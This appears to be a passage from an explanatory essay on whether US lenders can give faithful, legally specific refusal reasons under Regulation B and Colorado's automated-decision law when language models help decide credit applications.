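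Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score, or that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards, is not specific enough.

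### A legal test of faithfulness

A lender must give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal under the regulation. The CFPB's official interpretation, in *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender can't give a reason merely because it fits the applicant's file. This requirement is close to the definition of a faithful explanation.

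The interpretation also bars the lender from leaving out any principal reason, so a letter that contains only true statements can still break the rule. Researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether an omission makes a chain of thought unfaithful.

The law requires the explanation to be faithful but not necessarily plausible, so the lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The interpretation gives the age of a car as an example. If an applicant lost enough points on a scorecard for applying at three in the morning, the refusal letter would have to name the time of application.

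This test covers only which factors counted, so it is shallower than it looks. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Suppose a woman started a well-paid job in October, and a lender refused her because her income for the calendar year, divided by 12, was too low. "Income" would be an accurate reason, but it would not tell her about the averaging, which was also the fault in Robodebt.

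### A letter for the scorecard applicant

The applicant in the scorecard example had 100 points and needed 120. The interpretation accepts a comparison with people who narrowly passed. Against their averages, she was 20 points lower on late payments and 12 lower on credit use, but higher on the other two inputs.

| Reason in the letter | Does it meet the test? |
| --- | --- |
| **Late payments and share of credit limit in use** | Yes. These are the two inputs on which she fell short. |
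| **Late payments** | Doubtful. Credit use may also have been a principal reason. |
| **Time in job** | No. She scored above the average on this. |
| **Total score below the minimum** | No. The regulation specifically rules this out. |
| **Information in a credit report** | No. This names a source, not a reason. |

The second letter is doubtful because the interpretation doesn't define "principal". If the applicant had matched the average on late payments, she would have reached the 120 points she needed. Matching it on credit use would have taken her only to 112, so the bank could argue that late payments were the one reason that mattered. But those 12 points are more than half of the 20 she was short, and a cautious bank would name both reasons. The interpretation doesn't set a number of reasons, although it advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

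Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to list the main factors that lowered any credit score they used. Under the interpretation, this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars

The bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the first, Circular 2022-03, it rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated or opaque for the lender to identify its reasons. It also noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A lender using SHAP would therefore have had to show that the reasons SHAP identified were the ones the model had used.

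Under Circular 2023-03, lenders could not pick the closest reason from the checklists in Regulation B's sample letters if it didn't accurately describe the real one. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* reports that they were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, partly to reduce the burden on companies and to remove guidance that went beyond the law. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the step "not necessarily final" but says the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

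The duty remains, because the circulars only explained how the regulation applies. The regulation still requires specific reasons and the interpretation still requires accurate ones, with no exception for complex models. Refused applicants can still sue under the Act. But lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's explicit view on post-hoc methods, and lenders are under less pressure to validate them.

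Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three changes the bureau made to the regulation in 2026, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. The most important, in force since 21 July, removes the regulation's support for disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of her postcode and says so in its letter. If she finds out that this factor mostly excludes people of her ethnic group, she now has a weaker basis for challenging it under federal lending law.

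### What bank supervisors look for

Supervisors are more willing to trade explainability for performance. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors worldwide, describe serious weaknesses in post-hoc methods, including that there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is right. But they suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex ones to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

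This makes sense for a supervisor, whose main concern is whether the bank is sound. Records of thousands of loans can show whether a model predicts defaults well, even if nobody can explain its individual refusals. Regulation B, however, requires a lender to give its reasons for a refusal no matter how well the model predicts. A model could therefore satisfy a bank's supervisor but produce refusals that the bank can't explain as the law requires.

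### Colorado's new law

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Senate Bill 26-189), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, extends the duty to explain beyond credit to decisions about jobs, housing, education, insurance and health care. From 1 January 2027, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a business must give a person a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then request the data the system used, have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review. State and local governments are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), so a scheme like Robodebt would fall outside the Act.

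Describing the technology's role does not give a reason for the decision, and Colorado's attorney general proposed rules to fill that gap. The purpose statement for the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), included the principal reasons among the required disclosures. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that a business unable to give those reasons would not comply with the draft. The withdrawn 2022 circular took a similar position.

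The October draft was more detailed, requiring the notice to disclose any score or inference the business used, the data behind it and any factor that led to automatic disqualification, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). If a manager saw the system's recommendation and the decision matched it, the draft presumed that the system had influenced the decision. This presumption would make it harder for a business to avoid explaining a model by having an employee approve its output.

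The department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. They let a lender use its federal notice as the Colorado notice if that notice also meets the state's requirements, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). As of 27 November, the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on the rules, which become final 20 days after publication.

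It is uncertain when anyone will enforce them, because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the Act, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). A court order of 27 April prevents the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026). Refused applicants can't enforce the Act themselves, because it gives them no new right to sue.

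### Could a lender comply if a language model decided?

Regulation B does not forbid lenders from using language models. But a lender that simply copies a model's explanation of its own decision into the refusal letter has no good reason to believe the letter is accurate.

It is unclear which part of the interpretation would apply to a language model that reads a file and outputs "refuse". In a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate to the factors actually scored, but the model doesn't score separate factors. Regulation B calls all other systems judgmental. For those, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and here no person made the decision. Even if the model reviewed the whole file, the lender can't cite just any fact in it, because the letter must give the principal reasons and a fact that made no difference isn't one of them.

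The bank would do better to test the model by changing facts in the file. In the earlier invented example, credit use and the time of application both strongly affected the refusal rate, so the letter would have to name both.

Even careful testing can't guarantee that the letter is complete, because testing facts one at a time misses the effects of combinations. For a file with 30 facts, this requires 31 versions, including the original, and running each 200 times takes 6,200 runs. If the model answers without a chain of thought and the bank can read the probability of "refuse" directly, 31 runs are enough.

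The random draw also makes refusals harder to explain. If the model refuses the same file in only 110 of 200 runs, no fact about the applicant explains why she was refused rather than approved. The bank could remove the draw by always taking the more likely answer, but a trivial edit such as removing a comma might then reverse a close decision.

The tests might also show that race or sex was a principal reason. The bank would then have to say so in its refusal letter, which would amount to confessing to illegal discrimination. Banks that want to obey the law therefore have good reason to look for such an influence before they start using a model, but much less reason once it is making decisions.

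Adding a loan officer helps only in some arrangements. If the model rejects weak applications and the officer sees only the rest, an applicant rejected by the model must get the model's reasons, because the interpretation requires the reasons to come from the stage she failed. If the model only recommends a refusal and the officer decides, the letter gives the officer's reasons. But the officer may have taken those straight from the model's unverified explanation, and the AI Act's right to an explanation leaves the same gap.

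### Letting the model read and a scorecard decide

A bank can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to read the applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters and enter facts from them in a form. The bank then decides by applying a scorecard to the form.

Qing Lyu and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their language model translated each question into a program, for example in Python, and separate software ran the program to get the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model would write "36 + 59" in code and the software would do the addition. This method was more accurate than a standard chain of thought on nine of ten sets of problems, so getting a trace didn't require giving up accuracy. But the researchers acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque.

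For the scorecard applicant, the process might look like this:

1. The model reads her credit card statement and records a limit of $5,000 and a balance of $4,000, with the page on which it found each figure.
2. A program divides the balance by the limit and gets 80 percent.
3. The scorecard gives 10 points for that and adds her 25, 35 and 30 points for the other inputs, for a total of 100.
4. The program refuses the loan because 100 is less than 120, and selects late payments and credit use as the reasons.

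Every step after the first leaves a readable trace. A fixed template can turn the result into a letter, as MYCIN's templates did with its rules, so a language model doesn't need to write the reasons.

But suppose the model took the $4,000 from last month's column, and her current balance is $3,400. She is using 68 percent of her limit, which earns 30 points instead of 10, so her total should be exactly 120 and she would have got the loan without the misreading. The letter would still pass the federal test, because it correctly names the factors the bank scored.

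She might not notice the mistake, because Regulation B doesn't require the letter to include the figure. Colorado's right to see and correct the data would be much more useful to her, but it doesn't let people demand the correction of opinions, predictions or scores, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). If the form said "financial discipline: poor" instead of giving a balance, she might not be able to have it corrected.

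The separation therefore works only if the form asks for facts that a person can check against the documents. In the extreme case, a bank could have the model rate each applicant's "overall creditworthiness" from 1 to 10 and refuse anyone below 5. The second step would be fully traceable, but the model would still be making the decision.

Bias can also enter when a model reads an applicant's documents. Her name, which swayed models in the hiring experiments, might change how a model describes her work history. But bias is easier to test for when the model is extracting facts, because a balance has a correct value and a loan decision usually doesn't. A tester can change the name on a bank statement and check whether the model still finds $3,400. The bank can also remove the name before the model reads the document.

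A scorecard also leaves out any information it has no place for, such as an applicant's explanation that she paid late because she was in hospital. Adding the question "Was there a good reason for the late payments?" would again make the decision depend partly on the model's judgement. It would be safer to send letters with such explanations to a loan officer, who would then have to give her own reasons for the decision.

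In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, using a benefit claim as the example. A Bayesian network makes the decision instead of a scorecard. The network is a diagram of facts linked by probabilities, which experts specify in advance. The language model suggests a value for each fact, and the network prompts it to reassess them if the values contradict each other.

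The network can also allow for the possibility that the model has misread something. Suppose 70 percent of applicants have permanent jobs. The model correctly recognises 90 percent of permanent contracts, but mistakes 10 percent of temporary ones for permanent. If it reports that an applicant's contract is permanent, the probability that it is right is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

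The network would then use 95 percent in its calculation instead of treating the contract as certainly permanent, and anyone reading the trace could see the remaining doubt.

Leonelli's proposal is untested, and he calls the translation from text to facts its most technically uncertain part. The problems he leaves open include converting a language model's output into reliable probabilities. The consistency check wouldn't catch the wrong balance either, because $4,000 is as believable as $3,400. He also has a language model write up the network's result for the reader, so the letter could misstate the reasons even when the trace is faithful. Using a template instead would avoid that risk.

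A bank could instead have the language model summarise the file for a loan officer. Colorado's Act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, so the bank might not have to tell an applicant that a model was involved, even though a summary that emphasised her late payments and omitted her savings could determine the outcome. The exemption is less likely to cover a model that fills in a form for a scorecard, because no person reviews its output before the decision.
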